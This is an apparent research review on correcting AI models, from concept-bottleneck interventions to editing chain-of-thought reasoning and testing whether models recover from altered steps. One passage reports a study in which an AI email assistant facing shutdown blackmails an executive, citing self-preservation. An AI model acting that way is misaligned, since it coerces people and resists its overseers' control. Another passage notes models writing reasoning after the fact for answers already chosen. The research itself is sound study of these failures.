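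This ability did not reduce accuracy before correction. On the birds, the version that computes a new covariance matrix for every image named 69.9% of species correctly, against 67.7% for a comparable standard model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 71.7% and 69.7%. With corrections, concept and answer accuracy rose significantly faster than in the standard model, and the advantage over the other methods was clearest with only a few corrections. An older method that predicts each concept from those before it matched or beat the stochastic model only when the program corrected nearly everything, and it took about 15 times as long to run.

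Other models spread corrections in different ways. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026), the model matches parts of an image to learned example pictures, each with its own list of concepts. If a person says that a part is not red, the model can rule out every red example and take all the part's concepts from the rest. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy and passes corrections along it. When a program suppressed a wrongly detected concept, this model switched to the correct answer in 19% more cases than a comparison model without the hierarchy.

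### Choosing which concept to ask about

The simplest policy for someone who can check only a few concepts is to pick them at random. Another is to ask about the most uncertain concept, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that this worked much better than random choice on the bird photographs. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier selection policy that halved the error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random choice.

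This policy also works well with models that update related concepts. In the two-concept example, A and B both start at 0.5. Once a person confirms A, B rises to 0.8, so the next question can be about a concept that is still in doubt.

However, an uncertain concept may have little effect on the answer. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) choose which concepts to check by their effect on the answer. They approximate f with a set of small decision trees, each of which adds or subtracts points for the possible answers according to rules about a few concepts. For each image, the program finds the rules that apply and ranks them by how much their points differ between the possible answers. A rule is worth checking if it strongly favours one species over another.

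They tested this on a version of the bird photographs whose backgrounds differed between training and use. The tree model needed 7 checks to reach the accuracy that the original linear f reached after 30. Each check covered up to three concepts, and the trees also had the advantage of working with plain yes-or-no values. In a small test on news articles and restaurant reviews, the trees again chose well, while choosing by the weights in a linear f did worse than choosing at random. In one review, a customer praised the food and service but found the music a little loud. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it had detected a concept called "Customer Expectations" that wasn't in the text. Only the tree method selected this concept for checking, and one correction fixed the rating.

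Collins and colleagues used a policy they called Skyline to find out how good any policy could be. At each step, it tries the person's entry for every remaining concept and applies the one that most increases the probability of the true answer. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true answer and the person's entries in advance. But it shows that some questions are better not asked. The colour of a bird's upper parts was often among the last five concepts it chose, and by then the entries were lowering accuracy. A useful policy therefore has to account for whether the person can answer as well as whether the model needs help.

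Checking concepts also takes time. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts for whether each row, column and block contained every digit once. The models passed a board to a person when they could not meet a 99% accuracy target. With blurry images, the standard bottleneck model handled 58.8% of boards alone. The work saved was the share of boards the model decided minus the share of concepts a person checked, and it rose to 66.6% when a person could check up to three concepts on each of the other boards. Letting the person check all 27 raised the share of boards the model could decide to 88.5%, but the work saved was still 66.6%.

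### When the corrector is wrong

A model that updates related concepts also spreads the person's mistakes. In the two-concept example, suppose the person is right about A 80% of the time and says that it is present. A model that treats this answer as certain raises B from 0.5 to 0.8. If the person is wrong and A is absent, B is probably absent too, so the mistake has also moved B in the wrong direction. The independent model would have left B at 0.5. Across all cases where the person says A is present, B is present 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Entering 0.8 for A instead of 1 would give this figure.

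Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that human corrections can be wrong, and leave handling the user's uncertainty to future work. Their method accounts for the model's uncertainty about a concept, but when a person marks a concept as present, the correction has the same effect whether that person is confident or hesitant.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested unreliable correctors on pictures of fictional robots. Models had to sort the robots into two types using features such as head or foot shape. A simulated expert gave the right value for every concept 80% of the time. The table gives the percentage of robots sorted correctly when the models had the full list of relevant concepts.

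| Model and corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, always right | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Standard, right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Energy-based, always right | 87.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| Energy-based, right 80% of the time | 87.3 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 85.4 |

With the unreliable expert, the standard model did best after a single correction. Further corrections presumably replaced the model's values for concepts it already judged better than the expert did. The energy-based model lost accuracy after a few corrections even when they were all correct, so mistakes spreading to related concepts don't fully explain its poor results with the expert. With up to three corrections, the expert's errors lowered the energy-based model's accuracy by about 4 points and the standard model's by about 5. This test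 therefore gives no evidence that updating related concepts made the energy-based model more vulnerable to a bad corrector, although that is plausible.

It also matters which concepts the corrector gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model correct concepts by looking at the pictures, and it was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert. Across two sets of concepts, the expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the benefit of perfect correction, while the language model's gave it 11%. The difference came from one concept, whether the robot had knees. This concept needed correcting most often because the image model could only guess at it, but the language model could only guess too. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the benefits switched too.

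*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with people. In two studies with 705 participants in total, people decided whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw six concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The model was right on eight of every ten items, and the person made the final decision.

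People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for sparrows. But a model usually gets most concepts right, so even a low rate of mistaken changes can introduce many errors. At these rates, people would fix more concepts than they spoiled only if more than 29% of the email concepts, or 13% of the sparrow concepts, were initially wrong. Not every change was a considered correction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, lay participants made more changes with an inaccurate model, and some of these reversed earlier ones.

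Changing concepts had no measurable effect on accuracy for emails, where some concepts were vague, such as "operational tone". People were right on 82% of the emails where they changed a concept and 83% of the others. For sparrows, they were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Bogani and colleagues had picked sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six features, so their participants didn't face the hidden tails and backs that troubled those of Collins and colleagues.

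About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Those who changed concepts may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding participants who never changed concepts made no comparable difference for emails.

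## People editing a model's written reasoning

When a person corrects a line in a language model's chain of thought, the model has to rewrite the remaining steps and may repeat the same mistake, whereas a concept bottleneck model passes a corrected score through a fixed second stage. Zhou and colleagues describe a familiar exchange in which a user points out a faulty step, the model agrees, and its next solution contains the same error. Two systems from 2026 are designed to prevent this by changing the reasoning text itself.

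### Deep Interaction

In Deep Interaction, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, the user edits the reasoning trace like a document with tracked changes. A program compares the old and new versions and splits the trace into the text before the edit, the edit, and the text after it. It condenses the text before the edit by dropping filler phrases and masking numbers, and puts asterisks around the edit to draw the model's attention. It deletes the text after the edit, except for any section headings, because the later steps may depend on the mistake. A second language model then rewrites the result as a short hint. The system sends the original question and the hint to the first model in a new session, and the model writes a complete new solution.

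The masking and rewriting are meant to keep the model from writing the same wrong continuation again, which could happen in preliminary experiments when the edited trace was too similar to the original.

One example from Zhou and colleagues is a physics problem in which a string over frictionless pulleys connects weights of 10 N and 6 N. The model took the acceleration to be zero, got two tensions for the same string, 10 N and 6 N, and averaged them to 8 N. The user replaced this with a note that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 N divides between them in proportion to their masses. The model then solved the problem on the first attempt. By the user's rule, the lighter weight gets 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 N, so the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 N. The edit supplied the net force and the rule for dividing it, which is most of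 the solution, although Zhou and colleagues say it gave no computational hints.

### Editing compared with dialogue

Zhou and colleagues compared editing with correction by dialogue, in which the corrector sends ordinary messages that discuss the reasoning and suggest how to fix it. Both methods correct steps, so the results don't show whether correcting steps is better than correcting answers.

The main test set, STEM20K, has 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A solution passes if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The table gives the percentage of questions passed within each number of correction rounds.

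| | No correction | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 54.15 | 65.18 | 72.93 | 78.72 | 80.35 |
| Editing | 54.15 | 74.89 | 79.27 | 81.52 | 86.69 |

One round of editing corrected about 45% of the answers the model had gotten wrong, compared with 24% for one round of dialogue. With more rounds, dialogue made up much of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the correction rate, the percentage of attempts in which the targeted step ended up correct. The Qwen figures below are for Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese college entrance questions with images.

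| Model | Dialogue | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 72.5 | 78.2 |

The smallest model gained little. Its pass rate after one round was 41.8% with editing and 40.6% with dialogue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's own ability limited the gain, which makes sense because a model with a corrected step still has to work out the rest.

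It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the editing itself, because the model also receives the edited version in condensed form and without the earlier conversation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the step that processes the text around the edit, the correction rate fell by 23%. It fell by 18% when they removed the rewriting model and by 11% when they replaced the edit with three rounds of conversation history. Presenting the correction well to the model seems to matter at least as much as letting people make it directly.

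For the large tests, a program with access to the reference solution stood in for the user. On 200 hard problems that the model had failed, the program helped it solve 150 within four rounds, compared with 172 for students from leading universities, so the program was a reasonable substitute for these students. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on users who can find at least part of the error, and many people with a hard physics question cannot. In an "expert" version of the test, professional users could do some of the calculations themselves. The first-round pass rate on STEM20K rose to 82.36%, though some of that improvement came from the users' own work.

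Correctors also make mistakes. In one of the dialogue examples, the model had to compare two power sources using graphs of voltage against current, where a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. It misread the graphs and thought the wrong line was steeper. Instead of pointing this out, the corrector told it that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopted this false rule, and the two errors cancelled to give the right option, as in the second faulty pen solution. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit as closely as a correct one and make up reasons for it.

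### Co-FactChecker

*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, in which professional fact-checkers comment on a model's reasoning in ordinary language. A program turns the comments into edits, so the fact-checkers don't have to rewrite anything themselves.

The model first retrieves evidence about a claim, writes a reasoning trace, and chooses a verdict such as "mostly false". The expert reads the trace and comments on it. A small language model called the editor then sorts each comment into one of three types:

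- A removal deletes a step, for example one that relies on an inauthentic source.
- A change rewrites a step, for example one that confuses a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns.
- Guidance adds an instruction at the end of the trace about what to consider next.

For changes and guidance, the editor drafts several versions and another model picks the best. The program deletes the old verdict and the marker that ended the reasoning. The original model then continues from the end of the edited trace until it reaches a new verdict.

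Deep Interaction discards nearly everything after an edit, but Co-FactChecker keeps later steps unless a comment applies to them. With Co-FactChecker, changing 86 to 96 in the pen sum would leave "71 left" on the next line, and the model would have to detect that this result no longer follows.

In the automatic tests, a language model that could see the professional fact-check played the expert for up to three rounds. The table shows the systems' F1 scores for choosing the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. ExClaim has 987 claims, and AmbiguousSnopes has 172 that are neither fully true nor fully false.

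| | ExClaim | AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue with instructions to edit the trace | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Co-FactChecker, guidance only | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Here too, the dialogue baseline received comments on the reasoning. Co-FactChecker's lead over it was 0.04 on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals of −0.04 to 0.12 and −0.001 to 0.14. Both intervals include zero, so the lead could be due to chance. On AmbiguousSnopes, the lead was 0.08 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.02 with the two strongest models tested.

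The difference was clearer in the traces. On ExClaim, Co-FactChecker's final trace scored 0.36 for agreement with the professional article, against 0.23 for dialogue. Part of this gap arose because dialogue spreads the reasoning over several replies. When Sahnan and colleagues joined and summarised those replies, the dialogue score rose to 0.32.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both systems on one claim each. Overall, they preferred Co-FactChecker and found its single trace more useful and less effort to work with. They rated the potential of human-AI collaboration to speed up fact-checking at 3.3 out of 5. In one session, the system's editor misinterpreted a correct comment and made the wrong edits, and the reasoning was then hard to correct. Such a misinterpretation can't happen when people edit the text themselves.

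### Does overwriting beat adding a message?

Sahnan and colleagues argue that editing has an advantage that no message can match. Let s be everything the model reads before it decides, and L(s) its expected loss, meaning how wrong its decision will be on average. Let e be a faulty passage that supports the wrong verdict, and L* the lowest expected loss the model can reach from any text without e. Their main assumption is that, as long as e remains in the text and influences the decision,

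L(s) ≥ L* + β, with β > 0

A message only adds text, so e stays and the loss can't fall below L* + β. An edit can delete e, which lowers the bound to L*. Sahnan and colleagues also assume that the model can absorb only a limited amount of information from a correction, and that this limit is the same for edits and messages. The gap β would remain even without this information limit.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the main assumption. A passage can influence a decision without making it worse, because a model might avoid a mistake that is clearly marked as one. The result also compares the best possible edit with the best possible message, but a real editor may choose a bad edit.

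Co-FactChecker's own experiment gives a reason for doubt. The "guidance only" version leaves every faulty step in place, yet it kept half of the full system's lead over dialogue on ExClaim and three quarters of it on AmbiguousSnopes. Those leads are small and uncertain, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from where the guidance appeared. In Deep Interaction's example with the two weights, the final hint still mentioned constant velocity, which was left over from the original mistake, and the model solved the problem anyway.

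Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models a wrong draft solution with each question and told them to check it before solving the problem. On a hard subset of a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 52% without a draft to 17.5% with one. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, although both lost about 4 to 6 points on the 2025 problems. Telling the models that the draft was wrong generally did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where solutions can be compared as trees of operations, the new solutions still resembled the wrong draft.

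So faulty reasoning left in view often does harm, especially to weaker models, which fits Co-FactChecker's shrinking lead. But when the Nemotron models had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, they sometimes did better than they had without a draft. These cases may have been easier than average, since Cheng and colleagues selected them by whether the model had judged the draft correctly.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the two methods because it holds the edit constant. A program corrected the faulty passage in a model's response and deleted the text that depended on it. In one condition, the model continued directly from the corrected text. In another, it received the same text as a new message, with the whole conversation still in its context. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within nine rounds of correction.

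| Problems and model | Comments in dialogue | Corrected text as a message | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Science, Qwen 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Science, Gemma 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Overwriting did best in every row. On the science questions, though, most of the gain over ordinary comments came from supplying the corrected text, even with the faulty version still in view. Overwriting added another 1.6 to 8 points. Removing the faulty text may explain only part of that, because the model also continued a response instead of answering a new message. The models were small, and the program made appropriate edits only 40.6% of the time in a check on Gemma's mathematics solutions, so careful human editors might gain more.

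Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written research papers to improve summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated overwriting above dialogue on all five questions, including fatigue, but gave the highest ratings to a version that let them use both. They liked dialogue for restructuring a text, or when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it. However, most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from edited text.

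### Comments on steps compared with "wrong answer"

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting a model's steps with correcting only its answer. Models had up to ten chances to fix a wrong solution. In one condition, the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini explained which step was wrong and how to proceed, after seeing the reference answer and, if available, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

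On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick solved 22 (73.3%) with comments on its steps and 14 with only the verdict, a gain of 26.7 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gained 10.6 points, reaching 96.5%. The two other models in this comparison gained 26.7 and 33.3 points on AIME.

These differences are large, but the comments both located errors and used the reference solution to suggest what to do next. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of finding the faulty step from the value of a hint. Even with this help, the models stopped improving before they had solved all the problems the feedback should have enabled them to solve. An automatic classification attributed all the AIME problems that Claude 3.7 never solved to its failure to incorporate accurate feedback.

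Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, came closer to testing whether it helps to show a model only where its reasoning went wrong. They scored each step by how well it matched the steps in solutions that had reached the right answer, so nobody had to label steps by hand. When a model failed a question that required several facts, it got one more attempt. Some models were told only that their answer was wrong, while others also saw their previous reasoning with a score for each step. The scores included no advice on fixing errors, yet the rate of successful correction was up to 13.5% higher in the second group. Since only that group saw the old reasoning, the scores may not explain the whole gain.

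An example in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how feedback on the answer can go wrong. A model had used the right method on a competition problem but counted one case twice in its last step. After a general criticism of the answer, it abandoned the method and made a new error. When told instead that steps 1 to 4 were correct and step 5 counted one case twice, it changed only step 5 and got the answer right. However, that feedback also included the instruction to subtract 1, so the model had almost nothing left to work out.

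Telling a model only that its answer is wrong is easier than editing its reasoning, but the model may respond by just changing the answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that told a chemistry model its answer was wrong whether or not it was. Across three stages of training, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At the last stage, about 42 of every 100 first answers were right. Telling the model that all 100 were wrong would lose about 13 correct answers and fix about 4 wrong ones. Some answers would change on any second attempt, and the model saw only its previous answer, not its reasoning. A user who complains only about wrong answers would avoid the losses, but would still get a correct answer only about 6% of the time.

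## What a model does when one of its steps is changed

Someone who edits a line of a model's reasoning relies on the model to build on the new line, but the model may reject it or carry on as before. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did the reverse of a correction. They disturbed correct reasoning at one point and counted how often the model still reached the right answer.

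### Seven ways to disturb a trace

The study tested nine reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anyone can download these models, which have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The study used problems that all nine models had solved: 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic.

A program cut each trace at five points, after roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its text, and discarded everything after the cut. It then made one of seven changes, and the model that had written the trace continued from there. The table shows the changes for a problem about a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.)

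| Change | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|
| Correct step | Another model adds "500 + 10a + b" as a formula for the three-digit number |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewrites the whole trace up to the cut in different words |
| Random characters | Stray symbols make up a third of the last step |
| Wikipedia text | A paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution replaces the last step |
| Wrong step | Another model adds a plausible but false next step |
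| False fact | Another model adds an invented rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 |
| Unrelated reasoning | The start of a train of thought about biased datasets replaces the last step |

The model wrote eight continuations of each changed trace. Von Recum and colleagues counted the model as having recovered if at least five of them reached the right answer.

### How often the models recovered

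Most models recovered from most changes. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems on which models recovered after three of the changes, at the earliest and the latest cut.

| Model | Wrong step, early | Wrong step, late | Unrelated, early | Unrelated, late | Wikipedia, early | Wikipedia, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
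| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.7 | 99.0 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.3 | 99.7 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 76.5 |

Early changes usually did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model generally recovered least. But QwQ-32B did worse after late changes, and early unrelated reasoning led EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of the largest models, to a wrong answer about half the time.

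The figures for wrong steps may be too high. The study's example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem says that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct. If other steps labeled wrong were also correct, the models had no error to recover from in those cases.

Recovery depended more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 97.1% of them. The smaller model recovered 67.1% of QwQ-32B's disturbed traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% it recovered of its own.

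Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found much weaker recovery when they inserted a longer distraction, the first fifth of a model's own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. A model that is better at mathematics doesn't necessarily recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the models at ordinary mathematics problems, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

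The distraction did the most harm at the start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. This suggests leaving the restated question in place when editing the beginning of a trace.

Models also write more text when they recover. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, after a wrong step the median model wrote 16% more than in its original trace. The increase was 6% after a correct step from another model and 158% after the Wikipedia paragraph. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much whether the step was wrong or correct, so its extra length had little to do with the error.

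### Doubt, and what paraphrasing removes

After most of the changes, the models wrote sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after a change cast doubt on the earlier reasoning. Such sentences made up 15.3% of the sentences in unchanged traces. The share rose sharply after a change, returned to normal within about five sentences, and was slightly higher in continuations that reached the right answer.

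Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the rewritten traces expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22–62% less than they had originally. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although accuracy stayed fairly high. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover, and that a smoother style suppresses these expressions. Tools for human editing could have the same side effect if they tidy up the text around a correction.

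The evidence that accuracy fell because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt is only moderately strong. A language model classified 7% of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones as not equivalent to the original, so some may have lost content as well as hesitation. Adding the word "Wait" straight after each change on the logic problems tested the explanation more directly. This raised recovery by 3 percentage points after an early paraphrase and by 0.2 points after a late one. It raised recovery from early unrelated reasoning by 20.5 points, but recovery from wrong steps by less than 1 point, perhaps because most models already recovered from those.

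### Will the model accept a correct step?

A model can also check a correct step, using the same habit that protects it from false ones. When the program inserted the correct formula 500 + 10a + b, one model responded with "Wait", tried the number 23, got 523, and accepted the formula. The check took only a few sentences because the formula was easy to test.

Every reasoning trace in the study came from a problem the model had already solved, so recovery meant getting back to an answer it could reach without help. People correct a model when it has gone wrong, often on problems it cannot solve. The results don't show whether the model would build on a correct step in those cases.

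Li and Goyal came closer to that situation. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its reasoning with part of a correct trace from a stronger model. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested. Each model solved between 19.7% and 35.0% of the problems that were this hard for it. But 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the right answer, and models often rejected it and continued with incorrect reasoning. They made better use of guidance in programming, where they solved between 21% and 47% of the problems that were hard for every model. Since the guidance came before the model had written anything, this still isn't a test of correcting a mistake.

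Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning may have little effect partly because the sentence differs from what the model would have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes decide to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning. Sentences written by people or taken from other reasoning traces hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The effect was much larger when the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and kept one with the desired meaning. In some cases, this eliminated blackmail.

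A corrector could choose among alternative steps sampled from the model instead of writing a new one. That takes many samples, and it only works if the model sometimes produces the right step.

Deleting a step isn't reliable either, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans for carrying out the blackmail were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect.

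### Whether answers depend on the written steps

Correcting a step can fix the answer only if the answer depends on that step. In an early test of this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions and checked whether the answers changed. Larger models' answers often stayed the same even after substantial changes, according to Bao and Carpuat's *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026). *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a later version of the test, which replaced the reasoning with three dots or planted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. This version also found that models often write reasoning for an answer they have already chosen.

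*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests that answers depend more on the reasoning as a whole than on any one step. Changing or deleting a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Correcting one step may therefore not fix the answer if other steps repeat the mistake.

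The way researchers remove reasoning also affects the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports on models that decide whether to step in or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but when researchers replaced the missing text with neutral filler, they found that part of this effect came from the altered format. The content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence.

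The timing of a correction may matter too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's current answer after each step. The answer typically changed from a passing guess to a stable, confident one well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning once the answer stabilized shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

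However, an answer that looks settled can still be wrong. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) asked a small model for its answer at every paragraph break and stopped it when four answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model finish. Four matching answers may be a weaker sign of commitment than the high confidence that Scalena and colleagues looked for.

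### Repairing the reasoning behind a translation

Bao and Carpuat tested whether correcting a reasoning step also corrects the final answer. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which reasoned in writing before translating English sentences. In its reasoning for one sentence, Qwen translated a chick's "down" into Spanish as *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and the mistake carried over into the final translation.

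GPT-5.2 searched for such errors in 100 traces per model for each of seven languages. It flagged at least one in 73% of Qwen's traces and 80% of Ministral's. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of Qwen's traces and confirmed 93% of the flagged errors for Urdu, but only 50% for Spanish, where GPT-5.2 often flagged reasonable choices as errors.

The researchers then changed the faulty traces in several ways. They put each changed trace in the same model's prompt, switched off the model's own reasoning, and asked for a new translation. The table shows the percentage of flagged errors that this resolved. The "five languages" are German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

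| Change to the trace | Qwen, five languages | Ministral, five languages | Qwen, Urdu | Ministral, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the faulty sentence as uncertain | 3 | 49 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Delete the faulty sentence | 6 | 54 | 0.3 | 41 |
| Keep it and add a note explaining the error | 29 | 70 | 0 | 32 |
| Delete it and all later text, then reason again | 53 | 63 | 0.3 | 47 |
| Use a new trace written with the reference translation in view | 77 | 86 | 0.3 | 35 |

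Deleting the faulty sentence almost never helped Qwen. It seemed to help Ministral about half the time, but so did marking the sentence as uncertain, which left the wrong claim in the trace. So some of Ministral's errors may have disappeared only because the second translation came from a different prompt.

Resolving an error did not necessarily improve the translation. In the five languages, deleting the faulty sentences changed COMET, an automatic quality score that usually lies between 0 and 1, by less than 0.003 in either direction. Reasoning again from the error, with the help of a prompt that described the mistake, resolved more errors but lowered Ministral's score by 0.07 to 0.16. Bao and Carpuat attribute this drop to new problems in the rewritten part.

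Many of the Spanish repairs had no real mistake to fix. That doesn't explain the Urdu results, because annotators found a major error in 28 of 30 Urdu translations. The count of resolved errors may leave out some improvements. Qwen's COMET score for Urdu rose by 0.107 with the reference-guided traces, but only 1 of its 399 errors counted as resolved.

Step correction looks less promising here than in the mathematics experiments of Choi and colleagues, where overwriting a faulty passage helped. One likely reason is that a model can translate a sentence without using the trace, much as the energy-based model of Xu and colleagues could bypass its corrected concepts. The test also presented the trace as text in a prompt, and a model might respond differently to an edit made inside its own reasoning.

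### Finding the step to correct

Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could find the step that needs repair in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, asks a model to point to the first wrong step in a trace. Models of that time could often fix an error once they knew where it was, but struggled to locate it. Von Recum and colleagues gave the same test to newer reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of traces in which each model found the right place.

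| Task | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Keeping track of swapped objects | 62.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 53.2 | 64.3 |

GPT-4 was given worked examples and the other two were not, so the difference in ability is probably even larger than the scores suggest.

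A mistake in one step may become noticeable only in a later step. In the pen problem, suppose a model writes that the owner gives away 15 boxes, and then that 12 − 15 = −3 boxes remain. The negative number stands out, but the subtraction is right and the mistake is in the line before. A corrector who changes −3 to a more plausible number leaves that earlier mistake uncorrected.

In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed PRO, a method for tracing errors to their origin. A language model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks it again. It then lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and chooses the most likely.

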